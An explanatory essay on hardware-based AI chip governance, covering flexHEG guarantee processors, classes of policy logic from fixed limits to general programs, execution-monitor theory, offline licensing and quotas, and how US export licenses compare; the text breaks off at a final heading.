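# Which treaty and export-control rules AI chip governance policies would need to express

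## How an AI chip could enforce rules, and where the rules come from

AI chip governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the specialized chips that train and run AI models. At present it relies mostly on laws about who may buy the chips. Some proposals would build part of the enforcement into the hardware. A small secure processor beside each AI chip would store a policy, a set of rules that it checks before or while the chip runs a computation. The bodies in charge could replace that policy years after the chip is sold.

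The policy's contents would depend on the laws and treaties behind it. Some obligations only require comparing a number with a limit, so a manufacturer could build in the comparison and leave only the limit adjustable. Others seem to need a processor that can run whatever program a future regulator writes. A few depend on facts that no chip can observe, such as what a customer intends to do with a result.

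### The accelerator, the guarantee processor and the enclosure

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs many multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up most of the work of training and running a neural network. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Researchers measure the size of a training run by counting its arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP).

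A single H100 is far too slow to train a large model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 at full speed would need about 160 years for that. A thousand H100s at half speed, which is closer to what developers get in practice, would need just under four months. The largest models also have more weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) than one chip can hold. Developers therefore split the work over thousands of accelerators, joined by fast links over which the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. A device placed on those links can monitor much of what the chips are doing.

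That is roughly where the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, would put its controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research funding agency ARIA, describes a design with two main parts. The guarantee processor is a general-purpose processor between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, along with some of the accelerator's internal state, and it applies the policy. The secure enclosure is a physical shell around the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tampers with the shell, a detection circuit erases the secret keys inside. In a stricter version, the circuit also blows microscopic fuses in the accelerator, permanently disabling it. The design keeps this circuit separate from the guarantee processor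 so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

FlexHEG is a proposal, and its strongest form, which is integrated into the accelerator, would be slow to arrive. In *Part II*, the technical companion to that report, Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate that this version would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected chips in frontier development, counting from the day a manufacturer starts work. It would be quicker to retrofit existing servers with a guarantee processor, for instance by replacing the network card, or to install new firmware, the low-level code that runs a device's components. However, an attacker may find a retrofitted part easier to disconnect, and firmware has to rely on whatever physical protection the chip already has.

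### One decision, step by step

Suppose a policy forbids any training job above a certain number of FLOP unless the operator has permission. As an accelerator works on a job, its guarantee processor counts the operations and adds them to a running total in protected memory. If other accelerators are working on the same job, their guarantee processors send their own counts in records that Petrie and colleagues call receipts. Each receipt certifies one device's share of the operations, and one processor adds the shares up.

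The processor then compares the total with the limit in its policy. If the total is under the limit, the job continues. If it is over, the processor does what the policy's writers chose. It might stop or slow the accelerator, or it might let the job continue and report the breach to an inspector. It might also check for a license, a signed message that permits a chip to run until a set date or until a quota is used up, and let the job continue if the license is valid.

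Even this small rule needs a measurement (the number of operations), a memory (the running total) and logic (the comparison), and each can fail on its own. The comparison is very simple for a processor, but it is useless if the chip's owner can feed it a false count. A policy therefore needs trusted inputs, meaning measurements or signed statements that the owner cannot easily falsify. For several of the obligations that governments might want, obtaining trusted inputs is much harder than implementing the logic.

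### Signatures, attestation and updates

Receipts, licenses and reports travel through networks and computers that the chip's owner controls, so the parties would use digital signatures to detect forgeries. A signer holds a private key, which is a long secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Software combines the private key with a message to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed it, and the check fails if someone alters even one digit of the message. Working out the private key from the public key would take an infeasible amount of computing.

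A signature establishes who made a statement, but not whether the statement is true. This matters for certificates, which are signed statements by an outside body about a fact the chip cannot observe, such as who the customer is. If a customer deceives the certifying body, the chip will still accept the resulting certificate.

Remote attestation applies the same tool to the chip itself, so that a distant party can confirm what software the chip is running. When the chip starts up, a protected component computes a short fingerprint of the software it has loaded, and the chip signs the fingerprint with a private key sealed inside it. The distant party compares that fingerprint with the one for the software it has approved. The key must stay secret, because anyone who extracted it could sign false fingerprints on an ordinary computer. That is the reason for an enclosure that erases keys when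 someone breaks in. Some existing processors and accelerators already offer attestation as part of "confidential computing", which encrypts data while a chip works on it, and Petrie and colleagues want to build on those features.

Signed updates let the policy change after the sale without letting the owner change it at will. A device with Secure Boot runs only firmware that carries the right signature. Rollback protection stores a version number in secure memory and makes the device refuse older firmware, so the owner cannot go back to a version with a known security flaw or a looser limit. A flexHEG device would accept a new policy only with the approval of parties named in advance, who could range from the chip's owner to a group of states. It could also block the accelerator if the owner skips a compulsory update. Petrie and colleagues suggest these updates might be due every three months.

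A skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware could defeat any of these protections. Petrie and Aarne describe voltage glitching, in which the attacker disturbs the chip's power supply at the instant when Secure Boot checks the firmware's signature. On a device without defenses against this, the checking circuit can malfunction and accept an invalid signature, even though the attacker hasn't broken the cryptography. The device then runs whatever firmware the attacker has loaded.

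### Policies that report and policies that block

A reporting policy and a blocking policy can set the same limit. Under a reporting policy, the guarantee processor produces signed evidence about what the accelerator did, and people decide how to respond to a violation. Under a blocking policy, the processor prevents the violation.

Blocking requires more of the hardware than reporting does. For reporting, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that tampering with a large number of devices leaves evidence. A promise about future use is harder to enforce, because an owner who no longer cares about detection could break open the enclosure and keep using the accelerator. To prevent this, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the attacker gets through.

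Blocking also requires more of a policy's logic than reporting does. When a question is too vague for an automatic check, a reporting policy can pass the underlying records to a human inspector. Petrie and colleagues imagine the inspector reading them in a controlled room and leaving with only what they can remember. A blocking policy has to settle the question on the device, without a human. Its answer also has to be right, because a false alarm could halt a job running on thousands of chips, whereas in a report it would lead to an inquiry.

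The two can be combined. Petrie and Aarne describe firmware that needs periodic reauthorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. Renewal could depend on whether auditors have received evidence that the chip's use complies with the rules. People then make the difficult judgement, and the chip checks little more than a signature and a date. This approach might therefore work for obligations that are too complicated for simple logic, though it gives whoever grants authorization a great deal of power over the chip's owner.

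Whether to enforce rules automatically is also a political choice. Petrie and colleagues point out that automatic enforcement could bind even rogue actors and would be hard for a powerful state to abandon. They also concede that states may see it as a violation of their sovereignty, and that an agreement based on it could be less stable than one based on verification.

### Export controls and treaty limits

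These policies could take their rules from export controls, which already exist, or from a future treaty. Export controls are national laws that mostly govern what may be shipped to whom. In the United States, the Commerce Department administers them, and its main measure of a chip is total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operations. For an H100, that is 990 times 16, or 15,840. An official can calculate this from a data sheet before the chip leaves the factory, so the chip itself doesn't need to measure anything. If the chip is over the limit for a destination, the seller needs an export license, which is a government's permission to ship and is unrelated to the signed license that a chip might check while running.

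The controls on China show both this pattern and its limits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 20, 2026, that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with export licenses, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule applies to a product and a buyer. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened access further, including access to chips in overseas data centers where Chinese entities can rent computing power. Customs checks can't enforce a restriction on renting these chips, because it applies to who is using them and the chips never enter China.

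Treaty limits would govern what states and companies do with chips, including chips that never leave the country that made them. The most detailed treaty text published so far is a November 2025 draft by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think AI much smarter than humans could well cause human extinction. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits training runs above a FLOP threshold, monitors smaller ones, restricts some research, and keeps all but small groups of AI chips in monitored facilities.

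Under the draft, which does not assume that flexHEG exists, inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips while the coalition works on tamper-resistant mechanisms inside them. The aim of those mechanisms is finer control, which would permit more use of the chips for safe purposes with fewer inspections.

It is a proposal by researchers, and no government has adopted it. Scher and colleagues say that the political will is missing, and they list the United States giving up its lead in AI as one of the drawbacks. Their thresholds and definitions are still useful here because they are specific enough for an engineer to ask what a chip would have to do to apply them.

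No international agreement that limits AI compute is known to be in force or under negotiation as of December 2026. The United States and China have agreed to much less. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) The dialogue also covers methods of testing models, but *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that it contains no commitment to slow development. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, he and Xi Jinping agreed, by Bessent's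 account, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A chip would struggle to check compliance with this because it cannot detect whether an officer has read its output before acting on it.

### The dispute over general-purpose logic

Petrie and Aarne list 25 requirements for a full flexHEG system, and the first is that it can "execute general purpose logic". They want this flexibility because AI methods and the worries about them change quickly, and a data center built now may still be in use when governments settle on rules that nobody has written yet. Some of the rules Petrie and colleagues consider are also complicated. One would require developers to build a standard evaluation into any sufficiently large training run. Another would block particularly risky types of model above a low compute limit, so the guarantee processor would have to identify the type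 of model being trained.

Yet many proposed obligations look like comparisons between a number (a date, a distance, a count of chips or a total of FLOP) and a limit. For those, a manufacturer could fix the logic and leave a few parameters adjustable, so nobody would need to send new programs to the chip. The case for general-purpose logic therefore depends on which particular clauses fixed logic cannot handle.

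Each piece of logic in the guarantee processor adds code that must be free of errors, in a device that rival governments are supposed to trust. But the chip can enforce only the rules that its policy can express.

Even with general-purpose logic, a chip could not check every rule. In the original version of the flexHEG idea, which came from David Dalrymple, each device would check an agreed set of rules entirely by itself, with no software bugs and no need to report to anyone. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, judge this probably infeasible, at least for early generations of the hardware. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and many of the safety properties that a treaty might demand are not yet defined precisely enough for a program to test.

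## Kinds of policy logic, from fixed limits to general programs

Ranking rules by the kind of logic they use helps show which clauses need general-purpose logic. From least to most general, a rule can be a fixed limit, a limit with memory, a table rule, a shared count or a general program. Only a general program is delivered as new code after the chip is sold. Updates to the other kinds contain only numbers and list entries.

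### A rule that grows one clause at a time

Suppose a regulator starts with one rule, that no chip may perform more than 500 trillion operations per second, about half the speed of an H100. To enforce it, the guarantee processor reads a hardware counter every second and compares the reading with a stored limit.

```
if operations_last_second > SPEED_LIMIT:
    slow_down()
```

This is a fixed limit. The name in capitals is a parameter that the authorized bodies can change. The processor stores nothing from one second to the next, so the owner gains nothing by cutting the power.

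The regulator then adds a monthly allowance of 10²¹ operations per chip. A chip running at the permitted speed would use this up in about 23 days. The processor now needs a clock and a running total that survives a power cut, which makes the rule a limit with memory.

```
if month(clock) > counted_month:
    counted_month = month(clock)
    total = 0
total = total + new_operations
if total > MONTHLY_LIMIT:
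    stop()
```

The code is only slightly longer, but it requires much more of the hardware. The hardware must preserve the total when the power fails, or the owner could get a full allowance back by unplugging the server. It must also prevent the owner from pushing the clock forward, because each false new month would bring another allowance. The counter must be wide enough as well. An H100 at full speed would overflow a 64-bit counter in just over five hours, while the 12 bytes Petrie and Aarne set aside for a count of this kind would last about 2.5 million years.

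An exemption might then let a chip exceed its monthly allowance if it is at an approved site and its operator holds a certificate from an approved body. This makes the rule a table rule, because it now combines several facts with "and", "or" and "not", and looks some of them up in lists.

```
if total > MONTHLY_LIMIT
   and not (site in APPROVED_SITES
            and certificate_issuer in APPROVED_BODIES):
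    stop()
```

A manufacturer could make the combination adjustable too. The chip would store the rule as a table in which each row specifies a quantity, a comparison and a value, and fixed code would read the rows. Regulators could then write combinations that nobody had thought of when the chip was made, but only using the policy's vocabulary, which is the measured quantities and outside facts that a row can specify.

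Companies already control access to their data with rules of this form. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical one in Rego, a language for writing such policies. The user must have logged in with more than one form of identification, the device must have its security patches, the user's role must be on a list, the time must be within business hours, and a risk score must be below a threshold. But the policy has no field for the action the user is attempting. Someone would have to add that field, because no combination of the existing ones can replace it.

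Single comparisons cover very little of what organizations want from their software. *Brain API* (2026), which describes a system for controlling AI agents, starts with rules that compare one field with one value, optionally under a condition. These could express only 3 of the 49 real policies collected for the paper. Forty-five of the policies had to check the items in a collection, as in "every program must come from an allowed source", and 19 involved counting or adding. Even when rules could also test whether "all" or "any" of the items in a list met a condition, they could not express 21 of the policies, which needed arithmetic or general text matching.

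The proportions may be different for chips, since many proposed obligations concern a single quantity. But single comparisons cannot express a rule like "every chip in this job must be on the register", so a table for chips should include "all" and "any" from the start. It should also be able to apply two conditions to the same item, to distinguish a job in which one chip is both unregistered and too fast from a job in which one chip is unregistered and another is too fast.

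Under the regulator's rule, a developer could still spread a job over a thousand chips and perform 10²⁴ operations in a month while every chip stayed within its allowance. So the regulator adds a cap of 10²³ operations on any one job, however many chips share it. Because no chip can check this cap alone, the guarantee processors have to exchange and merge signed records, which makes this clause a shared count.

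```
for each (chip, count) in received_records:
    log[chip] = max(log[chip], count)
log[this_chip] = operations_on_this_job
if sum(log) > JOB_LIMIT:
    stop()
```

For each chip, the processor keeps the largest count it has received, so a record that arrives late or twice does no harm. Petrie and Aarne sketch a merge of this kind for training runs. A usable version would also have to handle chips that fail halfway through a job and owners who withhold records or present one job as several. It might well be the most intricate code on the device. But the same algorithm works for a limit of 10²³ or 10²⁶, and for ten chips or a hundred thousand, so nobody would need to send new code except to fix mistakes. Intricate logic needs careful design and auditing before manufacture, but it doesn't necessarily require a processor that accepts new programs afterwards.

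The last clause requires a job to stop if the model it is training fails the regulator's current safety test. This does call for a general program, because nobody knows when the chip is made what the test will consist of, and the regulator may replace it as methods change.

```
verdict = run(CURRENT_PROGRAM, observations)
if verdict != PERMIT:
    stop()
```

The `CURRENT_PROGRAM` parameter holds code, so the parties who approve an update have to understand what the new program will do. For a numeric parameter, they only have to compare the old number with the new one.

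One way to make this less daunting is to restrict the programs. *The Fabric Is the Cluster Driver* (2026) describes a system that turns policies for moving data between AI chips into small programs for the chips, network cards and memory switches. The system uses eBPF, a technology for loading code into a running system, and a verifier checks, among other things, that each program will finish within a bounded time. A guarantee processor could require new policies to pass similar checks. It would still be running general programs, though, and a program that always finishes can enforce the wrong rule.

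Alternatively, an outside body could run the test, so that the chip would only have to check a signed result. A table rule could then express the clause. The logic an obligation requires therefore depends partly on whether the chip or an outside body runs the test, so the treaty's wording alone may not determine it.

### Logic, inputs and foresight

The scale measures only a rule's logic. To work, a rule also needs trusted inputs, and a manufacturer can build it in advance only if someone can foresee its form. These three issues are easy to confuse because "flexible" hardware seems to resolve them all.

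A rule that a chip must stop if its user intends to build a weapon is simpler than the monthly allowance, because it needs only one comparison. But neither a faster processor nor updatable code would let the chip observe the user's intentions. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), separate two reasons why enforcement can fail. A mechanism may be unable to observe the events that matter, and then any other mechanism with the same observations will also fail. Or it may lack the computing power to prevent a violation with the information it has. A more powerful mechanism might succeed in that second case, so only that case is a reason to put more computing power on the chip.

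Inputs can also be wrong in ways that are harder to notice. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending one, including those deep in the system. Similarly, a counter that covered a chip's matrix circuits but missed its other arithmetic circuits would undercount, even if the comparison with the limit worked correctly. Petrie and Aarne list several sources a guarantee processor might use: the accelerator's memory, its instructions, its network traffic, its built-in performance counters and its power use. They favor combining independent sources, since an attacker would then have to falsify all of them to escape detection.

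Whether designers can foresee a rule is another separate question, and it has little to do with how hard the rule is to write. Engineers could write a shared count today, even though it is intricate. A future treaty might set a simple cap on how much data a chip exchanges with its neighbors each day, but fixed logic could not express that cap if the designers had left this quantity out of the vocabulary. Updatable code would solve the problem if the guarantee processor already observed the traffic, but not if the hardware had no way to measure it.

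General computation is therefore useful partly because a fixed vocabulary may turn out to be too small. A manufacturer could reduce that risk more easily by including measurements that no present rule uses.

### What a monitor can enforce by watching and halting

A guarantee processor that applies a blocking policy is what computer scientists call an execution monitor. Schneider studied monitors that observe a system's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. These monitors have no information about what the system will do later or what it would have done in other circumstances, and Schneider showed that they can enforce only safety properties.

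"Safety" has a technical meaning here: a safety property says that some bad thing never happens. Write σ for a complete run of the system and σ[..i] for its first i steps. A set P of acceptable runs is a safety property if every unacceptable run has a point of no return:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is some i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P.

The monthly allowance qualifies because any run that breaks it contains a first operation that takes the total past 10²¹, and nothing the chip does afterwards can undo the violation. The monitor only has to halt the chip just before that operation.

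By contrast, a rule might require the operator to eventually report the chip's use to the regulator. However long the operator has been silent, a report tomorrow would still satisfy the rule. No finite history proves a violation, so there is never a point at which the monitor should halt the chip. Replacing a simple monitor with a general program doesn't help, because no amount of computing power can establish from past silence that the operator will never report.

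Whether adding a deadline fixes this depends on the wording. "The operator must report every 30 days" is a safety property, since a missed deadline stays missed. A monitor that can only halt the system still cannot enforce it because, as Schneider explains for deadlines of this type, halting a system does not stop time from passing.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) makes this precise by separating the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. In the paper's example, a monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login. It cannot enforce a rule that the system must deliver something within three time units of a request, because the violation happens when the clock ticks past the deadline, and the monitor cannot prevent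 that tick.

A chip can enforce a reporting duty through the rule "the chip performs no operations when the last report is more than 30 days old". The operator can still choose not to report, but then cannot use the chip. The compulsory updates that Petrie and colleagues propose work in much the same way, except that a device whose rules have expired might fall back to a baseline set instead of stopping. Both rules are limits with memory, even though the underlying duty is to act.

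Hamlen and colleagues note that a monitor whose only response is to terminate a program cannot enforce a rule that the program must do something before it terminates. Such a monitor could not enforce a requirement that a chip erase a model's weights before it stops. Hamlen and colleagues also show that some violations are detected too late for a monitor to correct them, and conclude that Schneider's result gives only an upper limit on what monitors can enforce. Similarly, halting a chip after a model's weights have left it is too late, so the check has to come before the transfer.

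Watching a program run has an advantage over predicting what it will do. No algorithm can decide in advance, for every possible program, whether the program will ever take some forbidden step, and Rice's theorem extends this limit to a much wider range of questions about program behavior. A monitor avoids this problem because it only has to detect when the forbidden step is about to happen. This is one reason a rule about a running total can be much simpler than a rule about a program's purpose.

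Some policies can be checked only by comparing runs. One example is a rule that a chip's output must reveal nothing about a set of restricted weights. A single run can't show whether the chip complies, because that depends on whether different weights would have produced different output. According to Schneider's analysis, a monitor can't enforce such policies exactly. It can enforce a stricter substitute, for example that the chip sends nothing to the outside once it has loaded the weights, but this also blocks output that would have been harmless.

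### Security automata and the monitor's memory

Schneider represents monitors as security automata. An automaton has a set of states and a list of permitted moves between them. Each step that the system is about to take either matches a permitted move, and the automaton changes state accordingly, or matches none, and the monitor halts the system. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The substitute rule for restricted weights has the same structure:

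```
state = CLEAN
on load_restricted_weights:
    state = RESTRICTED
on send_outside:
    if state == RESTRICTED: stop()
```

Two states are enough here, so the monitor needs only one bit of memory. Other automata can have vast numbers of states, and the test attached to a move can be any computation that always finishes. Blocking rules from all five classes therefore fit this framework, and the limits of enforcement by watching and halting apply to general programs as much as to fixed limits.

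*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) ranks policies by how much of the past a monitor has to keep, from nothing to the full sequence of events. The shallow history automaton falls between these extremes and records which events have happened, but not their order or number. That is enough to enforce some well-known policies, such as the "Chinese Wall" rule that a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open those of a competitor. To enforce this rule, the monitor needs only the set of files that the consultant has already opened.

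A shallow history automaton records only the set of past events, so it cannot enforce rules that depend on their order. Suppose a chip may serve a model to users only if an evaluation has taken place since the last training step. The automaton would treat "train, then evaluate" and "evaluate, then train" alike, because both leave the same set of events. Fong shows that such automata can enforce more policies if they can also erase past events from their record. If each training step erases the earlier evaluation, the two histories look different, and the monitor can apply the rule with very little memory.

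The ranking also depends on what counts as an event. Fong observes that if every event includes its position in the sequence, a shallow history automaton can enforce everything that a monitor with the full history could. For a chip, trustworthy timestamps on records could therefore replace some of the logic for tracking order. His ranking places no limit on computing power, so a monitor with no memory might still run an elaborate program on the current event. A rule can need complicated logic without a large memory, or the reverse.

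In Schneider's framework, a policy's easy and difficult clauses can run in separate monitors, and the system has to satisfy all of them at once. The regulator could therefore add the safety test without moving its whole rule into updatable code. The speed limit and the cap on each job could stay in fixed logic, where a faulty new program could not loosen them. The exemption for approved sites is harder to separate. It lifts the monthly allowance for some chips, and an extra monitor can only add restrictions, so the exemption has to be part of the logic that enforces the allowance.

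## Time-limited licenses and usage quotas

The monthly allowance in the regulator's example rule renews automatically, whether or not anyone still wants the chip to run. Under a licensing scheme, the chip needs a new license once the current one expires or its quota is used up. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip needs no network connection. The owner can deliver the license on a physical drive.

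### Checking a license

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie 2024), an earlier paper by a flexHEG co-author, describes a minimal design. The license is a small file, signed by a regulator, with three fields: the chip it is for, a serial number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. The version below adds an expiry date so that it covers both time and usage limits.

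```
on new_license(L):
    if signature_valid(L, ISSUER_KEY)
       and L.device == this_device
       and L.serial > last_serial
       and 0 < L.quota <= MAX_QUOTA:
        last_serial = L.serial
        remaining = L.quota
        expiry = L.expiry

every second:
    remaining = remaining - usage_since_last_check()
    if remaining <= 0 or clock >= expiry:
        stop()
```

The signature check catches forged licenses. The device check prevents an owner from using one license on multiple chips, and the serial check prevents the owner from loading the same license twice. The chip records the serial number before it grants the quota. If it granted the quota first, an owner could cut the power before the chip recorded the serial number and then use the license again.

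The chip has to keep two permanent values, its own identity and the issuer's public key. In Petrie's design, the key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware protects it from substitution. Four other values change: the last serial number, the remaining quota, the expiry date and the time. If the remaining quota is lost, the chip can safely set it to zero. Losing the last serial number is riskier, because an owner who could restore an earlier value could reuse every license issued since then.

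Ordinary flash memory is a poor place to record how much of a license has been used, because an owner could copy the memory's contents, use up the license, and then write the old contents back. Signing the contents would not help, since the old copy also has a valid signature. Petrie prefers microscopic fuses, which the chip can blow but nobody can restore.

When its license runs out, Petrie's chip halts and checks its memory for another license. It could store several in advance so that a long job continues from one to the next. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also allows for a chip that keeps working at reduced capacity, which might leave the owner enough speed to save unfinished work.

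### Expiry by date and expiry by use

A license with only an expiry date needs a trustworthy clock but very little memory. Loading it twice does no harm, because the expiry date stays the same. A usage quota doesn't depend on the date, but it needs a reliable meter and a record of which licenses the chip has already used.

A time-limited license limits calendar time, while a usage quota limits operating time. For a chip that runs continuously, a 90-day license and a quota of 2,160 chip-hours are equivalent, because 90 days contain 2,160 hours. If the owner uses the chip only half the time, the license still expires after 90 days, but the quota lasts 180 days, provided that the meter counts only working hours and keeps its total through a power cut.

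| Situation | 90-day license | 2,160-hour quota |
|---|---|---|
| The owner runs the chip constantly | Stops on day 90 | Stops on day 90 |
| The owner runs it half the time | Stops on day 90, after 1,080 hours of work | Stops on day 180, after 2,160 hours of work |
| A thief takes it on day 30 and runs it constantly | 1,440 hours left | 1,800 hours left |
| The thief first stores it for a year | No hours left | 1,800 hours left |

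A 90-day license also caps use, since no chip can work more than 2,160 hours in that time. A usage quota has no deadline, so a thief with a thousand H100s and 1,800 hours left on each could eventually perform about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations at half their peak speed, nearly two-thirds of the estimated compute for training gpt-oss-120B. An expiry date is therefore the better limit for an issuer worried about theft, though a quota is fairer to an owner whose work comes in bursts.

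But Petrie's minimal design would give that owner little of the benefit. It counts clock cycles, which may continue while a chip is on but idle. Switching the chip off is worse, because the owner loses the rest of the license. Keeping the unused part through a power cut would require memory that the chip can rewrite but an attacker cannot.

Fuses make it hard to choose a license length. Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which at 1.7 billion cycles per second lasts just under seven days. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If each license uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept weekly licenses for less than two years. With 90-day licenses the same bits would last almost 25 years, but a chip could then lose up to three months of paid-for running time in a power cut.

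An expiry date avoids this problem but requires a clock that keeps time while the power is off. Petrie and Aarne say a guarantee processor should have a reliable real-time clock. They also describe a battery that keeps the enclosure's tamper sensors working without outside power, and the same battery could run the clock. A drift of a few minutes would hardly matter for a 90-day license, but an owner who could set the clock back would never need to renew it.

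If the clock fails, the chip needs the correct time from a trusted source. The chip could send out a random number and accept only a signed reply that contains both the time and that number, so the owner can't replay an old message. It should also reject slow replies, since an owner who held one back for a month would set the clock a month behind. Petrie suggests a similar exchange for chips that have no secure memory for serial numbers, in which the chip generates a random request at every start-up and the regulator signs it. This also works offline, but someone has to carry the messages both ways each time the chip restarts.

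To get around a quota of cycles, an attacker has to make the usage meter miss cycles that the chip performs. Slowing down the whole chip gains the owner nothing, because the work slows down with the count. Petrie proposes comparing several meter readings and canceling the remaining quota if they disagree. This would also penalize an honest owner with a faulty sensor, which is another reason to keep licenses short.

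Owners could also save up quota licenses. Someone with four unused quarterly licenses could run a chip for a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attestation that a chip has used its earlier licenses before granting more. A simpler remedy is to put an expiry date on every quota, so that hoarded licenses stop working. The chip would then need both a clock and a usage meter, but the code would need only one more comparison.

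### What the designs assume about present chips

The idea of offline licensing is older than Petrie's design. Petrie credits two reports from January 2024: *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND. The RAND report looked for technical features that might exempt chips from US export-control categories. Petrie says both reports surveyed several mechanisms without detailing any one design. They listed different ways to measure a chip's use. Kulp and colleagues had already noted that powering off a chip would forfeit its remaining budget.

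Petrie extended this work by asking how much of it could run on existing chips. The design requires a chip that verifies its firmware, blocks older versions, and has some memory that an attacker cannot easily change. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 describes the first two features, and Petrie infers that the chip also has the memory, since blocking older versions depends on it. It is unclear whether that memory has room left for used licenses.

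On those assumptions, Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and deployment within a year. A version with dedicated hardware would take two to four years. The licensing logic is probably simpler than that of the cryptocurrency mining limits Nvidia put into some graphics cards in 2021, because the chip does not have to detect what kind of work it is doing.

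These are one researcher's estimates, made without access to Nvidia's designs, and they concern the easier part of the problem. The harder part is getting licensing firmware onto chips sold without it, which will run indefinitely unless their owners install the update. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to install it, or make installation a condition of favorable treatment for future purchases, but neither measure would influence a smuggler who already has the chips.

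Firmware licensing also provides only modest security. Petrie expects physical attacks to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates firmware licenses on current chips as very unlikely to withstand attacks by a state, although security cameras and similar measures might help where inspectors have access to the site. Firmware licensing therefore seems better suited to deterring companies from reselling chips than to constraining a rival government.

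As of December 2026, no chipmaker is known to sell an AI accelerator that needs a regulator's license to keep running. The closest precedent that Petrie and Aarne mention is Intel's Management Engine, a small processor inside many of the company's chips. It supports theft protection and "capability licensing", so the industry already knows the general technique. But it serves a manufacturer and its customers, who have much less reason to attack it than a state bound by a treaty would.

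### What a US export license limits

The expiry date on a real export license limits only how long the exporter has to ship the goods. Under *Part 750*, the licensing rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), that period is generally four years. A buyer who receives a chip in the last week may keep using it for as long as it works, subject to any conditions on the license.

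Some licenses have terms other than four years. Licenses for goods in short supply last one year, and emergency licenses expire by the end of the month after the month of issue. BIS may also set a different period or extend one, for example for a multi-year project. The standard term can also change. *BIS Rescinds Biden Era Firearms Export Rule* reports that in 2025 BIS restored the four-year term for firearms licenses, which had been lasting only one year.

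For physical goods, the license also states a quantity and a dollar value. According to the eCFR's *Duration, renewal, and disposition of licenses*, US licenses for arms exports end after four years or once the exporter has shipped the authorized total, whichever comes first. A chip license with both a date and a quota combines the limits in the same way, except that its quota counts work done instead of goods shipped.

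Recent exports to China show that a quota on the number of chips does little to limit their use. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that US licenses allow each company up to 100,000 H200s, most of which must stay outside mainland China. This cap does not restrict how long each chip may run. A license also does not require the seller to export. Nvidia halted its sales to China in November despite US approval, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

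The other conditions mostly concern people and purposes. An export license covers only the items, end uses and parties described in the application. The rule BIS published in January (Federal Register, 2026) added a long list of certifications for H200-class chips going to China or Macau. Officials can verify some of them before the chips ship: a TPP below 21,000, testing by an independent US laboratory, and total exports of the product to China and Macau of no more than half the computing power sold to US customers. Others continue to apply after delivery. The chips must not serve a military end use, the buyer must screen remote users, and a cloud provider must not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission.

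An expiry date on the chip can't check any of these continuing conditions, but it can make revocation effective after delivery, which export law has no way to do. BIS may revoke an export license without notice and may order a shipment back while it is in transit, but revocation doesn't switch off a chip that is already in the buyer's data center. With a 90-day chip license, BIS could decline to renew, and the chip would stop within 90 days. Stolen or resold chips could be stopped the same way, provided that somebody notices the theft or resale. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a similar use under a treaty. If a government reports that some of its chips have gone missing, the other parties could deny those chips licenses and worry less about whether the loss was genuine.

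Officials could also make renewal depend on evidence about the other conditions, but a 90-day license would require about 16 decisions over four years instead of one, which BIS is not set up to handle. Its rules allow up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president, so a chip could stop working before its renewal got through the ordinary process. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* reports that processing has slowed, partly because of staff turnover and a long government shutdown. A workable scheme would probably have to renew licenses automatically unless an official objected.

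### Why a license is a limit with memory

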